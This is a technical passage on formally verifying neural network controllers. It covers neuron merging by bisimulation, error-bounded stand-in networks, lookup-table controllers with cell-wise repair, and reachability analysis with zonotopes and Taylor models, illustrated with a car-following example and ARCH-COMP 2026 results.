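Bisimulation, used earlier to merge states of the loop, can also merge neurons of a network. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) sorts the neurons of each layer into groups. Two neurons may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer, even if their individual weights differ.

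Suppose two neurons in the first layer of the car's controller, a and b, both compute ReLU(−0.5d − v + 10). In the second layer, one neuron computes ReLU(a + 3b) and another computes ReLU(2a + 2b), with weights taken from Prabhakar's example. Because a and b are always equal and each second-layer neuron's weights add up to 4, both of these neurons output 4a and may share a group. If the command is 0.05 times the first output plus 0.075 times the second, the merged network needs one neuron per layer, with a weight of 4 between them and a weight of 0.125 on the output. At d = 10 and v = −2, a is 7 and both second-layer neurons output 28. The old network commands 1.4 + 2.1 = 3.5 m/s², and the merged network commands 0.125 × 28 = 3.5 m/s².

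The algorithm for finding the groups resembles partition refinement. It starts with one group per layer, separates neurons with different activation functions or constants, and keeps splitting groups whose members receive different totals. This produces the smallest network possible with this kind of merging. The algorithm runs quickly even on large networks because it processes only the neurons and their connections, not the states of the loop.

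However, it compares neurons by their weights rather than their behaviour. The earlier neurons h₃ = ReLU(0.3p + 5) and h₄ = ReLU(0.3p + 1) stay separate because their constants differ, even though h₃ − h₄ − 4 is zero for every distance the car can travel. The merged network computes the same function as the original, so a command that depended on p before merging still does. At most, merging can show that an apparent dependence was never real, for example when the next layer gives two identical neurons the weights +1 and −1, which merge to zero.

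### Merging neurons that nearly agree

Training seldom produces two neurons with exactly equal totals, so Prabhakar also defines an approximate version in which the constants and totals may differ by up to δ. For example, with δ = 0.2, neurons that multiply the same input by 0.8 and 1.0 may merge. The merged neuron can use either weight, so it gives 8 or 10 for an input of 10. There is no longer a single best grouping. If a third neuron's weight is within 0.2 of the second's but not of the first's, the second can merge with either the first or the third, but all three cannot merge.

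Prabhakar proves that the output of a network with k layers changes by at most

b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1)

For ReLU networks, a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight, and b is proportional to δ and grows with the size of the inputs. With six layers of 50 neurons and weights up to 1, a is 50 and the fraction is about 10 billion. A bound like this is useless for a controller unless δ is almost zero, so practical methods calculate the error for the particular network. *Bisimulation-based reduction of neural network controllers* (Gupta and Prabhakar, 2025) applies the approach to networks used as controllers.

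Considering only the inputs that matter for the question also finds more mergers, because many neurons hardly vary over a small set of inputs. A sigmoid neuron's output, for instance, levels off at 0 and 1, so it stays close to 1 while the neuron's input is large. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) replaces each such neuron with a range. If a neuron's output lies between 0.98 and 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, the tool deletes the neuron and adds an unknown number between 1.96 and 2 to the next layer's constant. This is the same operation as freeing a state variable, so a safety proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

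According to Ladner and Althoff, an earlier method that grouped neurons by their behaviour on sample data still kept 80 to 90 per cent of them when it had to provide formal error bounds. In the journal version of their paper (2025), they report that their own method reduces large networks to a fraction of their neurons and cuts verification time to a similar degree. The smaller network is normally valid only for the set of inputs that produced it. In a control loop this set changes every cycle, so the tool repeats the reduction each time while it computes the network's output range.

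### Training a small stand-in

A more drastic method is to train a small network to imitate the large one and then calculate the largest difference between their outputs. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, do this by feeding both networks the same input and adding a layer that subtracts one output from the other. An ordinary verification tool then bounds this difference, and the largest value is the error ε. Before checking the small network, the prover enlarges the unsafe region by ε. If the small network's outputs stay outside the enlarged region, the large network's outputs stay outside the original one.

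The method was tested on 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each reduced from 300 hidden neurons to 20. The table gives total verification times across the 27 networks.

| | Networks | Time with the original (s) | Time with the stand-in (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in proves safety | 18 | 446 | 7 |
| Stand-in gives no answer | 9 | 1,792 | 6 |
| All | 27 | 2,238 | 13 |

Using the stand-ins reduces the total time by 19 per cent, to about 1,805 seconds. Checking them appears about 170 times as fast as checking the originals, but it leaves nine networks without an answer, including the slowest, and the prover has to return to the originals for those. Three of the nine are unsafe, and no stand-in could have settled them because a violation in the enlarged region may be spurious. The 13 seconds for the stand-ins apparently also exclude the calculation of ε, which requires analysing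 a combined network that contains the entire original.

This calculation is worthwhile when the prover uses the stand-in many times, as it does for a control loop, where the proof requires the controller's output range in every cycle.

### The error as a disturbance in the loop

If the stand-in's commands always stay within 0.5 m/s² of those from the car's large network, the prover can analyse the stand-in and treat the difference as a disturbance w between −0.5 and 0.5, as it did with the network's dependence on p. If the stand-in is the original two-neuron network, the result for the road-map correction applies, so the gap shrinks by at most 1.1 m and stays above 8 m. The car can keep running the large network because the model includes all of its behaviour.

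In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction*, Xiang and Shao (2023) apply this to continuous plants with sampled commands. In each cycle, their algorithm computes the smaller stand-in network's possible commands, widens this set by the error, and moves the plant's states forward. Their printed formula widens by only half the error, but their definition of the error requires the full amount. If one network always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1, the error is 1, and widening by one half would miss the original network's output. They report that the smaller network significantly reduced verification time on an adaptive cruise control system.

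The stand-in can leave out p as an input. Its error then includes p's whole effect on the command, and the prover can drop p from the model. But the error bound has to cover every distance the car may travel. For the weight of −0.001, the error grows by 1 m/s² per kilometre, so a stand-in without p has the same limit as a proof that frees p. In general, an error bound holds only over the input region for which the engineer computed it, so the proof has to show that the loop never leaves that region.

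### Carrying a proof over to a retrained network

Engineers also compare controllers when they retrain a network and want to reuse the old safety proof. Suppose the old and new networks' commands never differ by more than ε for the same input. After the first cycle, the two loops are in slightly different states, so the networks no longer receive the same input.

*Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) compares two networks on inputs that may differ. Two networks are (L, ε)-conformant if their outputs differ by at most Lδ + ε whenever their inputs differ by at most δ. A solver checks this on a combined network with two separate inputs. The check took less than a second for each of eight network pairs from the VerticalCAS benchmark.

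If the plant is linear, with next state Ax + Bu, and both loops start in the same state, their states after k cycles differ by at most

‖B‖ε · (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L

The norms ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ measure how much the plant can amplify a difference in the state or the command. The bound levels off if r is below 1 and grows exponentially if r is above 1. For the car with the hand-written controller, ‖A‖ is 1.1, ‖B‖ is 0.1 and L is 1, so r is 1.2. With ε = 0.5, the bound after 100 cycles is about 20 million, adding the difference in gap in metres to the difference in speed in metres per second. The disturbance analysis gave 1.1 m for the same error in the command, however long the drive. The conformance bound is larger because it adds the sizes of all deviations and ignores their signs, so it cannot account for the controller correcting them.

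Habeeb and colleagues encounter the same problem with a simulated rocket landing. For a rocket that starts at a height of 60, with L = 1 and ε = 2, their formula bounds the difference at 3.2 after ten one-millisecond cycles and at about 30,000 after a hundred. The measured differences were always smaller than the bound. They also tried a plant with r below 1, for which the bound after ten cycles was 1.3, but in that plant the height and speed shrink by a fifth every millisecond without any thrust.

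An engineer who expects to retrain the network can avoid this calculation by including a disturbance w, added to the network's command, in the first proof. If the loop with the old network is safe for every w between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², it is also safe with any new network whose command stays within 0.5 m/s² of the old one's on the same inputs. This holds because in each state of the new loop, the new command equals the old network's command plus some allowed w.

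### Removing an input

An engineer removes an input from a network by deleting every connection that leaves that input. In the network with the term −0.001p, this means setting two weights to zero. The result is the controller with hand-set weights, which a prover can verify with d and v alone.

The proof then applies only to the pruned network. If the car keeps running the old one, it still collides after 10,040 m. A proof about a stand-in with an error bound also covers the network in the car, but a pruned network is a new controller that the engineer has to test for how well it drives, verify and install. If it drives badly, it needs retraining without the input, which changes the other weights, so any earlier proof about them no longer applies. Bad driving is likely when the input carried useful information, as when the distance travelled helped to predict city traffic.

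Ordinary pruning removes individual weights to save memory and computation. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2026) cites studies that removed at least 95 per cent of the weights from control networks without reducing their performance. Such pruning rarely disconnects an input completely. If an input feeds 64 neurons and pruning removes 95 per cent of the connections at random, about three of the 64 remain on average, and the chance that none remains is less than 4 per cent. With 256 neurons, that chance is about 1 in 500,000. A single remaining connection keeps p in the cone of influence, so pruning meant to help the proof has to remove all of an input's connections together.

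Even then, the network may depend on the distance indirectly. If it also receives the amount of fuel used, it can estimate the distance from that, and the fuel record enters the cone in place of p.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert's Differentiable Weightless Controllers have no dense layers or weighted sums. The controller first compares each input with 63 thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the input reaches and a 0 for each of the others. If the first four thresholds for the gap were 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, the encoding of a 12 m gap would start with 1, 1, 0, 0. All further computation uses only bits.

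Two layers of lookup tables follow, usually with 1,024 tables in each. Each table reads six bits from the previous layer and stores one output bit for each of the 64 possible patterns. The controller then counts the ones in the second layer's output and converts the count into a command. If there are several commands, such as one for each joint of a robot, each has its own share of the tables.

Gradient-based training needs slopes, which bits and tables don't have, so the training method estimates how flipping a bit would change the result. It learns the contents of each table and which six bits the table reads. The trained controller is already a Boolean circuit, so translating it to a programmable chip involves no rounding. A proof about the circuit therefore applies to the controller on the chip, provided the chip uses the same thresholds and the same conversion to commands. The circuit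 always takes the same time, two or three clock cycles of 10 nanoseconds each in the standard version, which easily satisfies the synchrony hypothesis.

The following table gives the median reward over ten trained controllers on five simulated robots. The middle column is for ordinary networks with weights restricted to two or three bits.

| Robot | Ordinary network | Low-precision network | Lookup tables |
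|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

On four of the robots, the lookup tables lost little or no performance. The HalfCheetah still learns to run, but it runs more slowly. A version with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input raised its reward to more than 10,300, so the smaller circuit probably lacked capacity. Training requires far more computation than running the finished circuit, and Kresse and Lampert consider training feasible only in simulation.

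### What the wiring shows

Each table reads only six bits, so an engineer can list the inputs that affect the command by following the wires, without using a solver to compare two copies of the network. Humanoid has 376 inputs, and the trained controllers read 275 of them on average. The other 101 are outside the cone of influence unless the property or an equation in the cone uses them.

The car would benefit less. Its three inputs produce 189 bits, and the 1,024 tables of the first layer have 6,144 connections to them. For p to drop out, training would have to move every connection away from p's bits. Kresse and Lampert suspect that many connections in their larger controllers contribute little, and rewards were generally similar with only 128 tables per layer. Even then, the first layer has 768 connections, so an engineer who wants p removed from the car's controller should still withhold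 it from the start.

A bit wired to a table also may not affect the table's output. This is easy to check for one table, because its 64 entries form 32 pairs whose inputs differ only in that bit. If the entries in every pair are equal, the tool can cut the wire, much as it simplifies 0·p to 0. But two tables can both use a bit and have their effects cancel when the controller counts the ones. To find such cases, a solver has to compare two copies of the circuit, which in the worst case is as hard as for an ordinary network.

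The thresholds do limit the effect of an unwanted input. The controller ignores differences beyond ten standard deviations from the training average. If it learned from drives of 100 m, with all distances equally common, its last threshold for p would be at about 340 m. Beyond that point the command no longer changes with p, whereas the term −0.001p in the ReLU network keeps growing. The prover can free p over all distances by allowing any of its 64 bit patterns in every cycle. The proof may still fail, but not because the effect of p grows without limit.

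### Verifying and repairing cell by cell

The thresholds divide the state space into boxes, called policy cells. Every state in a cell produces the same bits and therefore the same command. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this to verify such controllers and repair those that fail, with a tool called ReachECO.

Suppose one cell covers gaps from 27.5 to 30 m and relative speeds from −0.5 to 0 m/s, and its command is −4 m/s². Because the command is fixed within the cell, the prover does not have to bound a network's output. The car's equations move the cell to gaps between 27.45 and 30 m and relative speeds between −0.9 and −0.4 m/s. This box crosses the cell boundaries at 27.5 m and −0.5 m/s, so the prover cuts it into four pieces and looks up the command for each. To limit the number of pieces, it can later merge boxes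 that fall into the same cell, but the merged box then includes some states the car cannot reach.

If a box can reach an unsafe state, ReachECO tries other commands for it. Often none helps, because a car that is too close and too fast will collide even if it brakes fully. The tool then goes back one cycle and looks for a command after which every resulting box still has a safe command. If that fails, it keeps going back a cycle at a time, as far as the initial states if necessary. It also records boxes from which no available command avoids a violation, so that later searches can treat them as unsafe.

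These searches produce lists of acceptable commands for the cells involved. A cell can have only one command, and two failures may require different ones, so a constraint solver looks for commands that satisfy all the lists and differ as little as possible from the originals. If there are none, the search goes back further. After each repair, the tool verifies again from the first cycle the change could affect. It stops when a new cycle adds no new states, which proves safety for unlimited time, or when it has covered a chosen number of cycles. It may also report that it found no repair.

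Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller the tool returns is safe in the model and that the search always ends, provided that the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. If the search tries every possible command, it also finds a repair whenever the cells and the over-approximation allow one. They call this exhaustive search largely aspirational, and in their experiments they give the tool only a few alternative commands.

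The repair adds a part to the circuit. This part detects the changed cells from the threshold bits and corrects the count of ones there, leaving the command in every other cell unchanged. It runs in parallel with the original circuit and adds no delay. The next table shows the results for a car that follows another, a car that steers around two obstacles, and three controllers that dock a spacecraft.

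| Benchmark | Policy cells | Cells changed | Time | Larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 6,724 | 91 (average) | 2 s | 10% |
| Obstacles | 40,000 | 39 | 42 s | 4% |
| Docking, first controller | 689 million | 5 | 15 min | 1% |
| Docking, second controller | 689 million | 0 | 23 min | 0% |
| Docking, third controller | 689 million | 3,309 | 65 min | 93% |

The five car-following controllers needed the repair because they collided in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. Afterwards, the proof ruled out collisions for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, since collisions carry a large penalty. The figures in the table are for runs in which the tool was given the states from which a collision is unavoidable. When it was given only the definition of a collision, and full braking was the only alternative it could try, it took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells.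 The benchmark lets the relative acceleration reach 100 m/s², about ten times gravity, so the repaired controllers would not suit a real car.

In the obstacle benchmark, 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller produced no collision, but the verification found a possible one in the third cycle. Some of the 39 changed cells lie where the simulated car almost never went, so the repair may have removed a rare fault or only a spurious violation. The docking controllers took more than 850 cycles to verify. No tool in the 2025 verification competition had verified that benchmark's own controller for the whole set of starting states, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger set.

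Retraining is the obvious alternative to such repairs. Retraining the car-following controllers on the failures the verifier had found led to a proof after 25 seconds on average, but it changed the command in 97 per cent of states, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO. For ordinary ReLU networks, retraining and verification took about half an hour, and the command changed in 48 per cent of states. Another method added local patches to a ReLU network and changed the command in only 1.2 per cent of states, but the verifier could not process the patched network, so there was no proof.

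None of these benchmarks tests whether sparse wiring lets a prover drop state, because they have two or four state variables and the property or the plant depends on all of them. Adding the distance travelled to the car-following controller, with the same 81 thresholds as its other inputs, would raise the number of cells from 6,724 to about 551,000. For Humanoid, even one threshold for each of the 275 inputs that the controller reads would create 2²⁷⁵ cells. ReachECO examines only the cells that the loop can reach, but Kresse and colleagues still name systems with more state variables as their most important open challenge.

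## Following all trajectories for a limited number of cycles

ReachECO moves boxes of states through the loop one cycle at a time and looks up one command for each policy cell. An ordinary network can give a different command at every point of a box, so a verifier has to bound them all together. Reachability analysis does this in every cycle and computes an enclosure, a set that contains every state the loop can be in at that moment. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the cycles analysed.

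### One cycle of the analysis

For the car with the original two-neuron network, the first enclosure is the box of initial states, with gaps from 10 to 30 m and relative speeds from −2 to 2 m/s. The sums entering the neurons range from −7 to 7 over this box, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 7, and the command u = h₁ − h₂ lies between −7 and 7 m/s². The plant's equations then give a next gap between 9.8 and 30.2 m and a next relative speed between −2.7 and 2.7 m/s. This box contains no collision, so the tool repeats the calculation from there.

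The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the plant and the network as a single function from the current state to the next. The verifier bounds each component of the next state over the whole enclosure of the current state. Repeating this each cycle gives a tube of enclosures around all the trajectories.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that the method is sound. The first enclosure contains all initial states, and if the enclosure for one cycle contains every state reachable at that cycle, the next one contains all their successors. Users can therefore trust the answer "proven". The answer "unknown" can mean either that the loop is unsafe or that the enclosure is too wide to prove it safe.

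For the car, plain boxes soon become too wide. In cycle 13 the box includes negative gaps, although the real gap never falls below 9.6 m.

A successful analysis covers only the cycles it has followed. The car with the weight of −0.001 on the distance travelled passes a correct analysis of 50 cycles because it is safe for those five seconds, but it collides after about 5,000 cycles.

### The link between state and command

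A loop with one state variable shows why the boxes grow. Let x' = x + u with u = −0.5x, and let x start between −1 and 1. Each cycle halves x. But a tool that stores only ranges computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, adds it to the range for x, and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for x'.

| Cycle | Largest x with separate ranges | True largest x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
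| 5 | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.001 |

The value 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 in the same cycle, but at x = 1 the command is −0.5. The ranges of x and u are both correct, but they omit the fact that the command always opposes the state. The controller stabilises the system only because of this relation, so an analysis without it treats the command as an arbitrary disturbance.

In the car example, the analysis loses such links in two places, and it has to keep both links to be useful. The first is within a cycle, where the command depends on the gap and the relative speed. Using that relation gives v' = 0.9v − 0.05(d − 20), which lies between −2.3 and 2.3 m/s instead of −2.7 and 2.7. The second is between cycles, where the tool puts d' and v' in a new box and discards the fact that the small gaps occur together with certain speeds. If the analysis keeps only the first link, the boxes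 still grow, but more slowly, and they first include a collision in cycle 23 instead of cycle 13.

Early verifiers for neural controllers often computed bounds on the network with one program and passed them to another that analyzed the plant. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), these combinations often had large over-approximation errors.

### Keeping the link with linear formulas

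The remedy is to store each quantity as a formula in the unknown initial state. Write the car's initial gap as d = 20 + 10α and its initial relative speed as v = 2β, where α and β can be any numbers between −1 and 1. The command is then −5α − 2β, and one cycle gives

d' = 20 + 10α + 0.2β

v' = −0.5α + 1.8β

After the second cycle the gap is 20 + 9.95α + 0.38β. Its smallest value is 9.67 m, exactly the gap the worst initial state produces. Because the loop is linear, the formulas stay exact for every cycle the tool computes, and the proof succeeds.

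A set in this form, a centre plus fixed multiples of numbers between −1 and 1, is called a zonotope. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. The formulas for d and v share the same α and β, which preserves the link between d and v. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) builds its method on this sharing by giving every component of the loop a formula in common symbols, which preserves the dependence between network and plant over many cycles.

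The gentler controller, u = h₁ − 0.4h₂, is not linear, so no single formula of this kind describes it. Let z = 0.5d + v − 10, which ranges from −7 to 7 over the initial box. The first neuron computes ReLU(−z) and the second ReLU(z). Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines. For the second neuron, the upper line joins the end points of the curve and is 0.5z + 3.5. The lower line must pass through zero with any slope between 0 and 1, for example 0.5z. Combining the lines for both neurons gives

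u = −0.7z + w, with w between −1.4 and 3.5

The term −0.7z keeps most of the link between state and command, and the rest becomes a disturbance w with a range of 4.9 m/s². If state and command had separate ranges, the command could be anywhere between −2.8 and 7 m/s², a range of 9.8. The smallest possible range for w is 2.1, from 0 to 2.1, because the two neurons are never active together, but bounding them one at a time doesn't account for this.

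In larger networks, the tool substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This needs little more than matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The tool can also adjust the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the final bound, since every permitted slope gives a sound bound. If a neuron's sum never changes sign over the enclosure, its two lines coincide and add no error.

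The disturbance w is independent of the state and of its own value in the next cycle, so its effects accumulate. Zonotope tools add a new variable for each such error, so a network with 100 uncertain neurons could add 5,000 variables over 50 cycles. To keep the formulas manageable, the tools merge the smaller terms into a box, which discards the dependencies those terms recorded.

### Curved sets

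Air drag grows with the square of the speed. If a car's speed is 30 + 2β, its square is 900 + 120β + 4β². A zonotope cannot contain the term 4β², so a tool has to replace it with a number between 0 and 4 that is unrelated to β. A polynomial zonotope can keep the term because it is a zonotope-like set in which the unknowns may appear as powers and products. Such sets can be curved and even bend back on themselves.

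This also helps with ReLU neurons. For sums between −7 and 7, ReLU(z) always lies between 0.5z + z²/14 and that value plus 0.875. The band between the straight lines was 3.5 wide, four times as wide as this one. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) introduced the method because the set of possible network outputs usually has a complicated shape, and convex enclosures, which cannot have dents, are often too coarse for a proof.

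Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are exact, but the number and degree of the terms grow with every operation. Tools therefore cap both and enclose the excess terms in a box. Sigmoid neurons and other non-polynomial functions also need a polynomial approximation plus an error range, and the error is treated as independent of the state.

A Taylor model represents a quantity as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Many tools use Taylor models for the plant because they can follow its continuous motion between samples. The interval widens over time and has no link to the other variables. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) point out that converting between Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network loses further dependencies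 in every control cycle. The accumulated error quickly makes the result useless, so they developed a method for combining the two representations, which the tool JuliaReach now uses.

A verifier needs a polynomial that is accurate over a whole set, but Taylor polynomials are most accurate near one point. Xie and Alanwar's alternative is Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole interval. They show how much this difference matters for the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest error of each approximation for inputs between −4 and 4.

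| Degree of polynomial | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for inputs closer to zero than π, about 3.14, so adding terms makes the approximation worse beyond that range. The limit comes from points in the complex plane where the sigmoid becomes infinite. If the network scales the input so that the sigmoid switches ten times as sharply, the limit shrinks to 0.314. A Taylor-based tool is therefore weakest where the controller switches from one behaviour to another. In the paper's experiments, changing only the type of polynomial turned some results from "unknown" to "proven". The change makes no difference if the loop contains only polynomials, because both methods represent those exactly.

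### Cutting the set into pieces

When an enclosure is too wide, a tool can split the set of states into pieces and analyse each one separately. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds on the network because fewer neurons can change sign and the remaining curves are closer to straight lines.

However, cutting the starting range into pieces is a poor substitute for tracking the link between state and command. In the loop x' = x + u, separate ranges for state and command widen every piece by half in each cycle. To keep the enclosure between −1 and 1, the tool has to start with 58 pieces for ten cycles and more than 3,300 for twenty. Formulas preserve the link, so one piece is enough for any number of cycles.

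Each additional state variable also multiplies the number of pieces. Two independent variables like x would need 58², or 3,364, combinations for ten cycles, and three would need about 195,000. Leaving out state saves the most work here. If the car might start anywhere on a one-kilometre stretch of road, and the tool cuts the ranges of d, v and p into ten parts each, it has to analyse 1,000 pieces with p and only 100 without it.

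If p always starts at zero, its starting range does not need to be cut, and the saving is smaller. The tool also does not have to cut every variable equally. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, six of which start at uncertain values, CROWN-Reach cuts three variables into eight parts each and one into two, which makes 1,024 pieces. Cutting all six uncertain variables into eight parts each would make 262,144.

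Following the enclosures for fewer cycles also limits their growth. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which looks for the states that lead to a given set. If the backward analysis finds a set of states from which the loop is certain to reach its goal, the forward analysis can stop as soon as its enclosure fits inside that set.

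### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in its 2026 category for neural controllers. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the purpose is to show what existing tools can do, not to rank them. All four tools ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Each team chose its own settings for every benchmark.

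CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. To find violations, CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA repeats it with enclosures, so that rounding errors in the simulation cannot produce a false alarm.

The twelve benchmarks include VerticalCAS, several pendulums, an aeroplane, a quadrotor and a spacecraft that docks with another. In the car-following benchmark, the lead car suddenly brakes, and the follower must keep a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 cycles. The model has six state variables, including the positions of both cars. The network, the plant and the requirement depend only on the difference between the positions, so the shift symmetry described earlier would remove one variable, although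 the tools solve the benchmark in a few seconds without this reduction.

The table shows a selection of the results, with times in seconds. It leaves out immrax, which analyses a different loop.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 66 |
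| Double pendulum, first network | 4 | undecided | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, second network | 4 | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | violated, 0.4 |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 |
| Aeroplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |
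| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |

Violations are quick to confirm because one violating run is enough. For the aeroplane, JuliaReach starts from the highest initial value of every variable, and the aeroplane leaves its permitted range within seven control periods.

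The number of state variables does not predict verification time well. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds but could not decide the docking benchmark, which has only four variables. Its enclosures for docking grew without limit, although its simulations looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the docking requirement, in which the permitted speed is a nonlinear function of the distance between the spacecraft.

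On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA because it had to analyse 1,024 pieces. If it had cut each of the six uncertain variables into eight parts, it would have taken about ten days at the same rate. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe only when each uncertain variable started within 0.004 of zero, rather than within 0.4.

The navigation results show how much training affects verification time. The two networks have the same size and task, but the engineers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that network about 180 times as fast as the other, and it had to repeatedly split the set of initial states to verify the slower one.

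The CartPole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, was difficult because its cycles are short. The network issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 cycles in which errors can accumulate. CORA completed a proof after shrinking the range of every initial variable to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set of initial states.

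None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop, errors in the network analysis pass through the plant and widen the range of inputs to the network in the next cycle.

### What changed since 2025

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware a year earlier. The four returning tools reached almost identical verdicts in 2026, and the docking benchmark remained unsolved.

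The largest change was in JuliaReach's running times. They fell from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 in 2026 for the ReLU network that controls the cart with the rotating weight, and from 40 minutes to 14 for the first double pendulum. The developers had rewritten the software for Taylor models but kept the same settings and numbers of pieces, so the gain came from faster code rather than tighter enclosures. Some benchmarks became slower. For example, attitude control went from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds.

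A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It verified a single pendulum, with two state variables, in 99 seconds by cutting the initial set into 1,400 pieces. JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds for the same proof. NNV uses star sets, which are convex. Where it could not solve a benchmark, its enclosures were too wide to decide the result.

### A different loop in immrax

In the competition, immrax modeled the network as recomputing its command continuously. The other tools modeled each command as held until the next sampling instant, as in a real digital controller. The immrax proofs therefore apply to a loop without cycles, and the tool's short running times (0.12 seconds for car following) are not directly comparable with those of the other tools.

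Verification can give the opposite result depending on whether the command changes continuously or is held constant during each cycle. Suppose x changes at a rate of u per second and the controller sets u = −25x. If the command changes continuously, x shrinks to zero. If the computer holds each command for 0.1 seconds, the value after one cycle is x' = x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so x overshoots zero and its magnitude grows by half every cycle. A correct proof for the continuous loop would not rule out this failure.

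The opposite happened in the competition with the single pendulum, which must be within a given range of angles half a second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for the sampled loop, but immrax found a run with continuous feedback that reaches the range too late. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation found by immrax in their results table but describe the benchmark as verified in the text, so it is unclear whether the tools disagree there.

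### CLIPPER: the whole run as one graph

The competition tools differ in how well they connect the network to the plant. CORA uses one kind of set for both, but its running time grows quickly with the number of variables and neurons. CROWN-Reach and immrax use fast methods for the network and must combine the results with a separate analysis of the plant. Other tools, including OvertPoly, translate both into a mixed-integer program, which becomes too large to solve if the network is big.

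*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, which applies linear bound propagation to both the network and the plant. CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one graph with a copy of the network and the plant for every cycle. For the car-following benchmark, the graph contains 50 copies of each. Bounds can pass through the whole graph without a change of representation, so a state in cycle 50 can still have a formula in terms of the initial state.

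Standard bound propagation provides bounding lines for neurons but not for arbitrary plant equations. CLIPPER first encloses each nonlinear plant function between two surfaces made of flat pieces over a grid, then encloses those surfaces between two flat ones. For the function x² between −1 and 1, with grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the pieces could be |x| above and |x| − 0.25 below. Horizontal lines then bound x² between −0.25 and 1. Each line can have any slope, because the tool then moves it up or down until it clears every grid point. The tool adjusts the slopes in 50 steps to tighten the bounds.

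If the bounds are too loose for a proof, CLIPPER splits the problem. Splitting the range of x at zero allows different bounding lines on each side. For positive x, the function lies between x − 0.25 and x, so the gap between the bounds shrinks from 1.25 to 0.25. The general procedure of bounding a problem and splitting it if the bounds are inconclusive is called branch and bound.

CLIPPER can make such cuts in any cycle. For example, it can separate high and low speeds in cycle 15, which tightens every plant formula that uses the speed and narrows the network's inputs from then on. It can also split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. It chooses the option with the largest estimated effect on the final bound.

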